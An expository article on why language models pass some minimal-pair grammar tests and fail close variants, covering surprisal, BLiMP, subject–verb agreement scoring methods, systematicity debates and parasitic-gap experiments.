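# Why language models pass some linguistic contrasts and fail closely related ones

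## What a minimal contrast tests and what consistency would require

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Linguists and computer scientists use sentences that differ in only one respect to test what these programs have learned about grammar and meaning. A model often gives the right answer on one sentence and the wrong answer on another that seems to require the same knowledge.

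*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) reports a clear case in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained the network to interpret small made-up languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on discs. The network correctly interpreted a phrase that translates as "green surround green after green thrice", but when the first word changed to "red", it often produced the wrong row of discs. The right answers are six green discs for the first phrase, and three green discs followed by red, green, red for the second. The first phrase is a weaker test, though, because every disc in its answer is green, so a network that put the two halves in the wrong order would still have passed.

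### Probabilities as a test of grammar

Given the beginning of a sentence, a model spreads probability over all the words that might follow. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how most current models acquire this ability: in training they see a sequence of words and try to predict the next one. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

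P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Such products soon become tiny, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, so a higher surprisal means that the model expected the word less. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

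"The author laughs" and "The author laugh" are an example from Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. With invented numbers, a model might treat them like this:

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| author | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| laughs | 1/512 | 9 bits |
| laugh | 1/4,096 | 12 bits |

The correct sentence totals 23 bits and the incorrect one 26. The 3-bit difference means the model gives the correct sentence 2³ = 8 times the probability, so it passes. Both sentences begin with the same two words, so comparing "laughs" with "laugh" would have been enough here. That shortcut fails for "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", because the error is in combining "most" with a later "ever". Marvin and Linzen therefore compared complete sentences.

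The two sentences about the author form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one respect and only one is acceptable. An item is a single scored unit, either a minimal pair or a test question. The contrast is the linguistic distinction that a set of pairs tests, here singular against plural agreement. A sentence frame is a fixed sentence with slots, such as "The [noun] [verb]", which a program can fill with different words to make many items. Marvin and Linzen produced about 350,000 pairs this way. A frame's score depends on whether every verb counts equally (the equally weighted score) or in proportion to how likely the model is to produce it (the model-weighted score).

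Researchers compare pairs of sentences because a sentence's probability reflects what it is about as well as whether it is well formed. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. Suppose speakers make an error with a small probability ε, and each error can take K forms. A correct sentence with message m then has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε). The same sentence with one particular error has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε)ε/K. Dividing the first by the second removes P(m) and leaves K/ε, which is large however odd the message is.

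The cancellation works only if both sentences express the same message. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". Hu and colleagues point out that people on Earth write far more often about one moon than about several, and that "The moon emerge" is most likely an erroneous version of "The moon emerges". If messages about one moon are more than K/ε times as common, the ungrammatical sentence gets the higher probability even in a model with flawless agreement.

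Leivada and colleagues, to whom Hu and colleagues reply, object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. A model with real grammatical knowledge, they argue, should show a probability threshold that separates good sentences from bad. Marvin and Linzen had already noted why it cannot: a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and their probabilities add up to no more than one, so some must fall below any positive threshold. The objection still holds in one respect, because success on a pair shows only which of the two sentences is more probable, which is less than a judgement on either.

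The other method is to ask the model directly, in a prompt, whether a sentence is acceptable or what it means. This requires more than grammatical knowledge, since, as Hu and colleagues observe, a model that had never encountered the word "grammatical" would fail such a test even if it knew sentence structure. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, used both methods on 1,444 minimal pairs. For the direct questions, they labelled the two sentences A and B, asked which one followed standard Ukrainian, and then asked again with the sentences swapped. Ten of the 19 models chose the same letter both times on more than 95% of the pairs, so their answers were almost no evidence of how well they knew Ukrainian.

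Comparing sentence probabilities can also mislead. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 4 further trained to follow instructions. It scored 59% when they compared sentence probabilities and 88% when they asked it yes-or-no questions about the same English pairs. Training a model for dialogue changes the probabilities it assigns to standalone sentences, and grammar is only one influence on those probabilities.

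### The argument from systematicity

Uneven results are of theoretical interest because of an older dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Goodale and Mascarenhas make the same point with a longer sentence, noting that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This property is called systematicity. Someone who learned a language by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack it, because one can learn any entry without learning the rest. They might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

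Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute the difference to the fact that sentences have parts. If English allows the pattern noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then anyone who masters the pattern can understand all the combinations. If sentences had no parts, understanding "John loves the girl" would no more imply understanding "the girl loves John" than understanding "rabbit" implies understanding "tree". The same reasoning applies to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations behind the two thoughts must share their parts. A mind with only one of these abilities would be "punctate". No such mind has been found, and a theory of mind that allows for them has to explain why there are none.

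They were criticizing connectionism, the attempt to model thought with networks of simple connected units, from which today's language models descend. Such a network can learn both abilities, but its basic design doesn't guarantee that it will learn the second along with the first.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that symbolic systems, which compute with explicit parts and rules, are not guaranteed to be systematic either, even though their symbols can be recombined. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can write a rule that lets "Ann" appear only as the person who does the introducing. But they answer that such a rule is more complicated than one that lets any name stand anywhere, so a symbolic system is systematic unless someone deliberately prevents it. This claim is weaker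 than a guarantee, but it is reason enough to look for gaps in a network's abilities.

Looking for gaps tests a model's behaviour, which is systematic if the model treats all items that fall under the same rule alike, whichever words they contain. Explaining that behaviour is a separate task. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four handles this language perfectly, but it doesn't explain why all four are there, since removing one would leave the other three working as before. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, complain that research on neural networks often conflates behaviour with its explanation, citing Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose claim was about internal representations, and then testing only behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas make the same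 criticism of Lake and Baroni, who had presented their network as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument.

A failure is ambiguous too, because a model can have competence, the underlying knowledge or mechanism, and still perform badly. Performance on a particular occasion also depends on memory, distraction, noise and the demands of the task. People stumble over "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited resources, since readers often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Vegner and colleagues compare models with young children, who may fail a test out of boredom. Similarly, a network might contain systematic representations that a later stage of processing doesn't use. They also describe the opposite error, in which certain animals seemed to grasp the relation "same" but were only responding to how varied a set of shapes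 was.

An appeal to performance can excuse any failure unless the experimenter names the interfering factor and the failure shrinks when that factor is removed. The appeal meets this condition for human readers, who make fewer errors when they have pencil and paper. For a language model, the experimenter has to find an equivalent of pencil and paper.

### Four sources of apparent inconsistency

When a model gets one item right and its near twin wrong, the cause may be chance. Chat systems usually draw the words of an answer at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers in different runs. If a model answers each of two items correctly in 80% of runs and is asked each question once, it will get exactly one of them right with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Nearly a third of such pairs would look inconsistent even though the model is equally accurate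 on both items. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this problem. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested whether models could tell who did what in nested sentences. It averaged ten runs per question for ordinary models but used only one for reasoning models, which cost more to run. Comparing the model's probabilities directly avoids the problem because nothing is drawn at random.

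Sensitivity to irrelevant wording persists from run to run, so repeating the prompt will not expose it. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that makes small edits to test questions, and gives examples in which a doubled space or a typing error turned a right answer wrong. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each model but barely changed average accuracy, because some wrong answers also became right. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that a model is stable on individual items. Reversing the order of the two sentences revealed a related weakness in the Ukrainian models that kept choosing the same letter.

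Sometimes the test item is at fault. About twenty people judged each of 348 sample pairs from BLiMP, a widely used collection of English minimal pairs in 67 sets. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found 19 pairs (5.5%) in which no more than half of the judges chose the sentence that BLiMP counts as correct. For example, the judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". Tang and Qu do not call these pairs invalid, because dialect or the nature of the task may explain some of the results. But a model that fails one of these pairs makes the same choice as at least half of the human judges.

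Other pairs differ in more than the feature being tested. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model that favoured the wrong sentences, on average, in 24 of the 67 sets. In the set about leaving out a verb's object, the good sentences use verbs such as "buy" and "investigate", while the bad ones use "listen to" and "boast about", so a preference for certain verbs could look like a grammatical error. Scoring can also go wrong. Madhusudan and colleagues' automatic marking rejected "cross-examined" because the answer key read "cross-examine the lawyer". The remedy is to have people check the items. Language models are a poor substitute. Tang and Qu found that pairs that people accepted but a Gemini model flagged were 18.9 percentage points harder for the ten models under test, so deleting those pairs would hide real failures.

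A model may still have learned a rule only for some words or structures. White and Arase rebuilt the BLiMP pairs with common, rare and very rare words. Accuracy on agreement held up well with rarer words, and on some pairs it improved. On one set of passives, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 15 points between common and very rare words. One such item pairs "Splicers weren't readjusted" with "Splicers weren't flounced", so a model has to know that "flounce" normally takes no object. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not count a failure to know this as a failure of systematicity, because they treat systematicity as a property of syntax, not vocabulary. A speaker may know the word "cat" without knowing the expression "deciduous conifer". Human judges also struggled with the rare words. In the sets White and Arase had picked because models did worse on them, the share of judges' answers that were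 "cannot decide" rose from 16% to 33%.

A very low score can reflect a consistent habit. Ukrainian has a special form of a name for addressing someone, and Babarytskyi and colleagues found that models gave the correct form the higher probability in only 15% of pairs, against 95% for subject–verb agreement. Guessing would have produced 50%. Part of the deficit arises because the correct forms tend to break into more pieces, and each piece multiplies the probability by another factor below one. Correcting for length raised the figure only to 32%, so the models still favored the wrong form with some regularity.

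If a model had learned a rule only in part, it would instead get some words right and others wrong in the same sentence frame, even though it handles all of those words correctly elsewhere. This split would persist across repeated runs and rewording that preserves the contrast, and native speakers would find the sentences easy to judge.

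## Changing one word in a fixed sentence

Subject–verb agreement is convenient for testing whether a model has only half learned a rule, because the rule is the same whatever the verb means. In the present tense, English verbs take -s after a singular subject and no ending after a plural one, apart from a few irregular verbs such as "be". In the standard test, a researcher fixes the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compares the probabilities the model gives to two forms of one verb, "are" and "is". "Cabinet" makes the test harder because it is singular and comes right before the verb. Linguists call such a noun an attractor.

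Researchers who build these items by hand usually fill the verb slot with only a few verbs. For one kind of relative clause, the verbs were "like", "hate" and "love". A model that inflects all three correctly gets a perfect score, even if it would fail on "encounter" or "employ".

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that this test does not directly measure either of two things researchers might want to know. One is whether the model can inflect any verb correctly in a given sentence, which systematic behaviour requires. The other is how often the model will produce a correct form when it chooses the verb itself. They devised a separate score for each.

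### Three scores for one frame

Let c be the beginning of the sentence and ℓ a verb, with ℓ₊ its correct form and ℓ₋ its incorrect form. For a single verb, the standard score is

1 if P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c), and 0 otherwise.

The equally weighted score is the average of these ones and zeros over a large set of verbs L. The model-weighted score adds up probabilities instead:

Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)], with both sums running over all the verbs in L.

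It is the chance that a verb sampled from the model's probabilities has the correct form, given that the verb is in L and in one of the two forms.

Newman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language that has only two verbs, "be" and "exist". The sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", and the correct forms have a total probability of 0.7. The individual figures below are invented to fit that total.

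| Form | Correct? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| are | yes | 0.6 |
| is | no | 0.1 |
| exist | yes | 0.1 |
| exists | no | 0.2 |

If the researcher happens to test only "be", the standard score is 1.0. The equally weighted score is 0.5, because the model fails on "exist". The model-weighted score is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

The real experiment started with 3,562 verbs from two text collections and an online verb list. It tested four models from 2018 and 2019: two versions of BERT, one of RoBERTa, and the largest GPT-2. BERT and RoBERTa fill a gap using the words on both sides of it, while GPT-2 uses only the words before it. Both forms of a verb had to be single entries in a model's vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265 verbs per model. Vocabularies tend to keep common words whole, so the excluded verbs were probably rarer on average.

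| Position of the tested verb | Model | Standard | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence ("The author *laughs*") | GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Embedded sentence ("The pilots said the author *laughs*") | GPT-2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Embedded sentence | BERT (cased) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| After a prepositional phrase ("The keys to the cabinet *are*") | GPT-2 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
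| Inside a relative clause ("The senators that the skater *meets* are young") | BERT (cased) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| BLiMP agreement frames | GPT-2 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The equally weighted score was almost always lower than the standard one, so the hand-picked verbs had made the models look more systematic than they were. In embedded sentences, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the wrong form for roughly 440 of its 1,265 verbs, or about a third.

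Some of those failures may come from the test. GPT-2 predicts the verb without access to the words after it, so after "The officer" it could predict "experience" as a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". The test would count that as an agreement error. Newman and colleagues point out that this ambiguity doesn't arise when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb. GPT-2's score still fell from 0.96 to 0.76 after prepositional phrases, so the ambiguity cannot account for the whole gap. The verb list also includes words that aren't verbs, such as "growth", "safety" and "the". The vocabulary requirement must have removed some of them, but any that survived would unfairly lower the equally weighted score. Nobody measured how well people do on the same verbs.

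### Verbs the model would use itself

The failures were concentrated among verbs to which the models gave low probability in the sentence. Newman and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the most probable or the least probable part of each model's predictions. In one type of relative-clause frame, the cased version of BERT had an equally weighted score of over 94% when the researchers left out only the least likely tenth of the probability. For verbs in the bottom 0.001%, the score was below 80%. Across models and frames, scores on unlikely verbs dropped by up to 40%. The scores at the extremes are based on little evidence, since those ranges often contained very few usable verbs.

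The model-weighted score shows, however, that the models mostly inflect correctly the verbs they would actually use. GPT-2 failed on a third of the verbs in embedded sentences, but it would rarely have chosen any of them. Its model-weighted score of 0.96 means that wrong forms held only 4% of the probability. A verb fails only if its wrong form is more probable than its right one, so the failing verbs together held at most 8%.

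Hand-picked verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes" and so scored only 0.67 on the three standard verbs. But the verbs it considered most likely were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it gave the correct form of each a higher probability than the incorrect one. "Meets" had a probability of 0.20 and "meet" 0.048. The equally weighted score counts this pair as a complete success, although a program sampling between the two forms would write "meet" about one time in five. A model-weighted score can therefore be lower than an equally weighted one, as in the relative-clause row of the table. Because the two scores measure different things, a gap between them is not in itself a number of errors.

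Many systems that generate text discard the least likely words before choosing one. In the same relative-clause frames, sampling from all of BERT's predictions gave a correct form 91% of the time, and sampling from only the top 60% raised this to 97%. A user of such a system would seldom see the failures that lower the equally weighted score, but those failures are still evidence against the claim that the model has a rule for all verbs.

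Minimal pairs written by people are also less useful for predicting what some machine translation models will write. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) examined distilled models, which learn from the output of another translation model. They did poorly on these pairs because their training data had no text of that kind. To predict what such models will write, the paper recommends building test pairs from machine-generated text. Pairs written by people remain useful when a system has to handle improbable text, for example when a client dictates the terminology.

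### Neighbouring sets of pairs in BLiMP

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests many rules of English grammar besides agreement. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, called paradigms, which a program generated from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. GPT-2 chose the acceptable sentence in 81.5% of pairs, and individual people did so in 88.6%. A simple model that looked at no more than five words at a time scored 61.2%, so counting common word sequences is not enough to do well.

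GPT-2's overall accuracy on agreement was within about two points of people's, but it was 22 points lower on sentences such as "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" than on sentences without an attractor. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that such errors may arise because models use narrower patterns or surface cues instead of a general agreement rule. But people also make agreement errors in these structures, so a drop in accuracy alone cannot show that a model lacks the rule.

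Paradigms that test two sides of the same rule are more revealing. The last column of the table gives the average for seven newer models (versions of Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), which White and Arase tested on newly generated pairs made from common words.

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | People | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad. | The same with "who" instead of "that" | 97% | 97% | 96% |
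| Nina has learned who most men sound like. | The same with "that" instead of "who" | 56% | 77% | 25% |
| There aren't many lights darkening. | There aren't all lights darkening. | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Each book is there disturbing Margaret. | There is each book disturbing Margaret. | 24% | 76% | 36% |

The first two rows concern the link between a question word and a gap, the place where the thing asked about would normally stand. "Who" needs a gap later in its clause, and "that" doesn't allow one. The error in the first row is "who" without a gap, and the error in the second is "that" with one. A model that had learned this rule should pass both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore conclude that success on the first paradigm is not clearly based on the rule, and that a claim about any grammatical concept needs evidence from several paradigms.

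This gap remains in newer models. The seven models averaged 39.5% on BLiMP's original sentences for the second row, lower than GPT-2's score.

A constant preference for "that" over "who" would produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "that" is always 6 bits less surprising than "who", and that breaking the rule about gaps adds 4 bits of surprisal. In the first paradigm, the sentence with "that" is less surprising by 10 bits. In the second, it is still less surprising by 2 bits, so the model fails nearly every item. But the gap has changed the difference by 8 bits, whereas a model that had not learned the rule would show no change. Researchers can detect this only with a crossed design, which tests "who" and "that" in the same sentence with and without a gap. Warstadt and colleagues recommend a crossed design for a related kind of restriction on questions, and such designs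 later became central to the dispute over parasitic gaps.

The last two rows may have a similar explanation. "There is" very often begins a sentence, while "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" sounds odd even though it counts as correct. About a quarter of people's judgements went against it. When White and Arase asked six of the newer models yes-or-no questions, accuracy on the two difficult paradigms rose to 52% and 74%. So some of the apparent failure depends on scoring by sentence probability, though 52% is still close to guessing.

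Comparing whole sentences can also hide errors. If "are numerous" is much more common than "is numerous", a model may give "The cats are numerous" the higher probability even though it wrongly favours "is" right after "The cats". Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence scoring with scoring at the critical word and found broadly similar averages but different results on some paradigms.

### How meaning enters a sentence's probability

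The theory that Hu and colleagues use to justify minimal pairs also explains when these pairs give misleading results. A model that has learned a rule can still assign a higher probability to a sentence that breaks it if that sentence suggests a much more common message. GPT-2's preference for "The moon emerge" is an example.

The same reasoning applies to unlikely verbs. If a model gives the verb "experience" a very low probability after "officer", the noun reading can easily be more probable. The less likely the verb, the more easily other readings of the same string can decide the comparison. This may explain some of the decline that Newman and colleagues found, but how much is unknown.

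Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, using small GPT-2 models and larger Llama 3 models.

The first prediction is that the two probabilities in a pair should rise and fall together. If a correct sentence has a log-probability of about log P(m), where m is its message, then the version with one error has about log P(m) + log(ε/K), where ε is the chance of an error and K the number of forms it could take. A rare message lowers both by the same amount. The two were strongly correlated in the data, but this is weak evidence on its own, since two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities on almost any theory. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the sentences' meanings. Hu and colleagues used another network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning,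 and found that the correlation generally weakened as the two meanings differed more.

The second prediction is that the more two paired sentences differ in probability, the more they differ in how acceptable people find them. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Some of the published pairs had little wording in common. One set a sentence about bruised apples against "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore removed the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. The differences in probability and in ratings were correlated in both languages. In English the correlation was weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, as the theory predicts, but the Chinese results did not clearly show this pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may have varied too little in meaning, or that the network used to measure meaning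 was worse in Chinese. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

The third prediction is that probability will separate correct from incorrect sentences poorly once they are no longer in pairs. Take two messages, one common and one rare, and suppose that an error always costs 10 bits:

| Message | Surprisal of the correct sentence | Surprisal with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 bits | 30 bits |
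| Rare | 40 bits | 50 bits |

Within each pair, the correct sentence is clearly more probable. But the incorrect sentence with the common message (30 bits) is more probable than the correct sentence with the rare message (40 bits), so no probability cut-off separates the two correct sentences from the two incorrect ones.

A standard measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores better than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In this example it is 0.75, because the correct sentence scores better in three of the four comparisons. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from several English collections and found that separation never exceeded 0.75, although the same models were right on about 80% of the pairs. Low separation is therefore compatible with a model that ranks every pair correctly, but equally with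 one that has learned less. The result answers an objection to minimal pairs but doesn't show how much grammar a model has learned.

Supporters of the theory can also easily excuse failures, since almost any two sentences differ slightly in message. Like an appeal to performance, this excuse needs independent evidence, such as a failure that disappears in better-matched pairs.

### Word frequency and sentence length

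Sentence length and word frequency affect a sentence's probability, though they have little to do with its grammar or particular message. Long sentences tend to have low probabilities, and so do sentences with rare words. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) reports that both factors significantly affect models' probabilities but have little effect on people's judgements of acceptability.

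A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. For a sentence of N words it is

SLOR = (1/N) × Σ [log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − log P(wₙ)]

The subtraction removes the effect of each word's overall frequency, and dividing by N removes the advantage of short sentences. SLOR and simple averaging per word were the best of the five measures that Hu and colleagues tried on unpaired sentences, but neither gave a separation above 0.75. Correcting for frequency and length cannot remove differences in message between sentences.

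Tjuatja and colleagues criticize the assumption that every model needs the same amount of correction for length and frequency. Their alternative, MORCELA, lets these adjustments vary by model. A fixed correction could make one model look closer to human judgement than another merely because it suits that model better.

In minimal pairs, much of the effect of frequency should cancel, since both sentences usually contain equally rare words. Tests by White and Arase support this. Their common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of English, and their very rare ones about 0.016 to 0.16 times per million. Rare words made sentences much less probable for every model, but accuracy on the pairs fell only slightly. Among the seven base models, which had no further training to follow instructions, the largest drop was from 78.6% to 76.0%, in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and the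 smallest was from 78.1% to 77.5%, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Length doesn't explain the remaining decline. Sentences with very rare words contained about as many words as the others, but the models split them into more pieces, an average of 14.0 compared with 9.7. When White and Arase compared only pairs with similar numbers of pieces, the average decline grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points.

They also checked whether the models relied on familiar combinations of words, such as a verb with its object. In a large corpus of American English, 17.7% of the combinations from the common-word sentences never occurred, compared with 86.3% for the very rare words. Accuracy changed little by comparison, which is hard to explain if the models had simply memorised which words go together.

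Averaged over all the agreement paradigms, accuracy rose from 83.4% with common words to 85.8% with very rare ones. It rose more, from 66.3% to 74.7%, when an attractor stood in a relative clause. White and Arase attribute the gains to common words forming familiar sequences that happen to favour the wrong verb. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favours "have" over the correct "has". In the rare-word version, "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals", no familiar sequence favours the wrong verb.

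This need not contradict the 2021 finding that models do worse on unlikely verbs, because the two studies varied different things. Newman and colleagues measured how likely a verb was in a particular sentence, where even a common English word can be very unlikely. They also kept the frame fixed and allowed verbs that made little sense in it, whereas White and Arase replaced the nouns as well and chose words that suited the frame. The newer results show that rare vocabulary alone need not damage agreement, but they leave open whether current models would inflect a thousand different verbs correctly in one fixed sentence. Training experiments such as *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026), which control how predictably subjects and verbs occur together, come closer to isolating the cause.

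Invented words make a stricter test, because a model cannot have learned from its training text which verbs go with them. Warstadt and colleagues had suggested testing agreement this way before crediting a model with an abstract concept of number. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) reports such a test, with 180 pairs of verb forms, attractors between subject and verb, and "wug" and "wugs" in place of the real subjects. The paper concludes that language models, including ones that also process images, generalize beyond the word combinations they have seen.

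Other recent evidence is less favourable. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compared people with small models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. One experiment used sentences in which buildings acted on vehicles, a combination that suits verbs such as "shelter" and "house". Whether the sentence was active or passive affected every model's accuracy but not people's, whose results were 4.89 times as probable if there was no such effect as if there was one.

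## Parasitic gaps: how the choice of test sentences changed the verdict

BLiMP's pairs with "who" and "that" cover only the simplest part of what English speakers know about questions. Two groups of researchers tested some of the same networks on other parts, which are much rarer in ordinary text, and reached opposite conclusions. A third group then got much higher scores from one of those networks by changing the test sentences.

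### Fillers, gaps and islands

Linguists call the question word in these sentences a filler. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the filler is "who", and the gap comes after "with". Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, give the four possible combinations, with an asterisk before the unacceptable ones:

| | Gap | No gap |
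|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know who you talked with yesterday. | *I know who you talked with Mary yesterday. |
| No filler | *I know that you talked with yesterday. | I know that you talked with Mary yesterday. |

A gap can be a long way from its filler. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2022) gives the example "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night". But some phrases, which linguists call islands, can't contain a gap. "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night" is unacceptable because the gap is inside a relative clause attached to "the lion".

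The subject of a clause is usually an island too. "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage the campaign severely" is unacceptable because the gap after "about" is inside the subject. Removing "the campaign" creates a second gap, after "damage", and makes the sentence acceptable: "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely." This means that they know which person the story is about, and that the story is likely to damage that same person. Linguists call the gap after "about" a parasitic gap because it is acceptable only when the other gap is present.

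Phrases joined by "and" behave similarly. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is acceptable, with gaps after "met" and "annoy". "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is not, because only the first phrase has a gap. The acceptable pattern is called across-the-board movement.

Both constructions help test what a model has learned. A model could get all the simple questions right by predicting exactly one gap for every filler. That rule gives the wrong answer here, because once the model has matched "who" to the gap after "about", it would predict no more gaps.

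### Opposite conclusions from similar tests

Linguists care about these rules because children come to follow them despite hearing very few sentences that demonstrate them. Many conclude that some of the knowledge must be innate, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. Language models can help test the premise that the evidence is too sparse, because if a network with no obvious built-in grammar can learn a rule from text, the text must contain enough evidence for it.

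Wilcox, Futrell and Levy measured how the choice between "what" and "that" changes the surprisal of a later word. They call this difference the wh-effect. Writing S for surprisal, a model that has learned the basic rule should satisfy both of these:

S(yesterday | I know what the lion devoured) − S(yesterday | I know that the lion devoured) < 0

S(the gazelle | I know what the lion devoured) − S(the gazelle | I know that the lion devoured) > 0

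An earlier "what" should make "yesterday" less surprising directly after "devoured", where it reveals a gap, and "the gazelle" more surprising, since it fills that position. Each comparison uses the same word with and without "what", which largely removes the effect of how common the word is.

Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-2, its larger successor GPT-3, two older recurrent networks, and a simple model based on five-word sequences. The neural networks showed both effects on 63 sentences, whether the gap was a subject, an object or the object of a preposition. The effects weakened inside islands, as they should. They conclude that, for these rules, the evidence counts against the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They report the size of the effects instead of the share of items passed, so a very slight preference for the right continuation doesn't count as a success.

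Lan and colleagues agreed that networks handle the simple cases but doubted that this was enough. They tested seven networks. The two smallest had learned from about as much language as a child hears in ten months, and the largest from as much as a child would hear in over 36,000 years. All seven gave "you" a higher probability than "soon" after "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", although only "soon" leaves the gap that the sentence needs. The networks also failed on a similar pair with across-the-board movement.

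The result from one pair of sentences could be an accident of wording, so Lan and colleagues wrote small grammars that generated 8,064 items for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. Each item was a set of four sentences, one for each combination of filler or no filler and final gap or no final gap. The large number is a little misleading for parasitic gaps, because those items always compare "you", "us" or "Kim" with "soon" or "eventually", which makes only six pairs of critical words.

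### Direct preference and difference-in-differences

Lan and colleagues scored the items in two ways. Both start from the difference

Δ = S(word that fills the position) − S(word that reveals a gap).

A positive Δ means that the model expects a gap more than it expects an object. The direct-preference test requires Δ to be positive in the sentence with "who". The difference-in-differences test requires only that Δ be larger with "who" than with "that":

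Δ(who) − Δ(that) > 0

The second test accounts for a model that assigns "you" a higher probability than "soon" almost everywhere. It uses a crossed design like the one Warstadt and colleagues recommended.

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, give GPT-2's figures for one of the original items:

| Beginning of the sentence | Next word | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother | you | 4.14 bits |
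| I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother | soon | 22.98 bits |
| I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother | you | 5.77 bits |
| I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother | soon | 23.34 bits |

With "who", Δ is 4.14 − 22.98 = −18.84 bits, so GPT-2 assigns the wrong word about 470,000 times the probability of the right one. With "that", Δ is 5.77 − 23.34 = −17.57 bits. The difference-in-differences is −18.84 − (−17.57) = −1.27 bits, so GPT-2 fails this item on both measures.

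The failure on the direct-preference test is the less informative of the two. "Soon" is nearly as surprising in the sentence with "that", so most of the 18.84 bits have nothing to do with the filler. Across all the original items, the words that reveal a gap were about 11.5 bits more surprising on average than the words that fill it. A model passes the direct-preference test only if its knowledge of gaps outweighs that difference.

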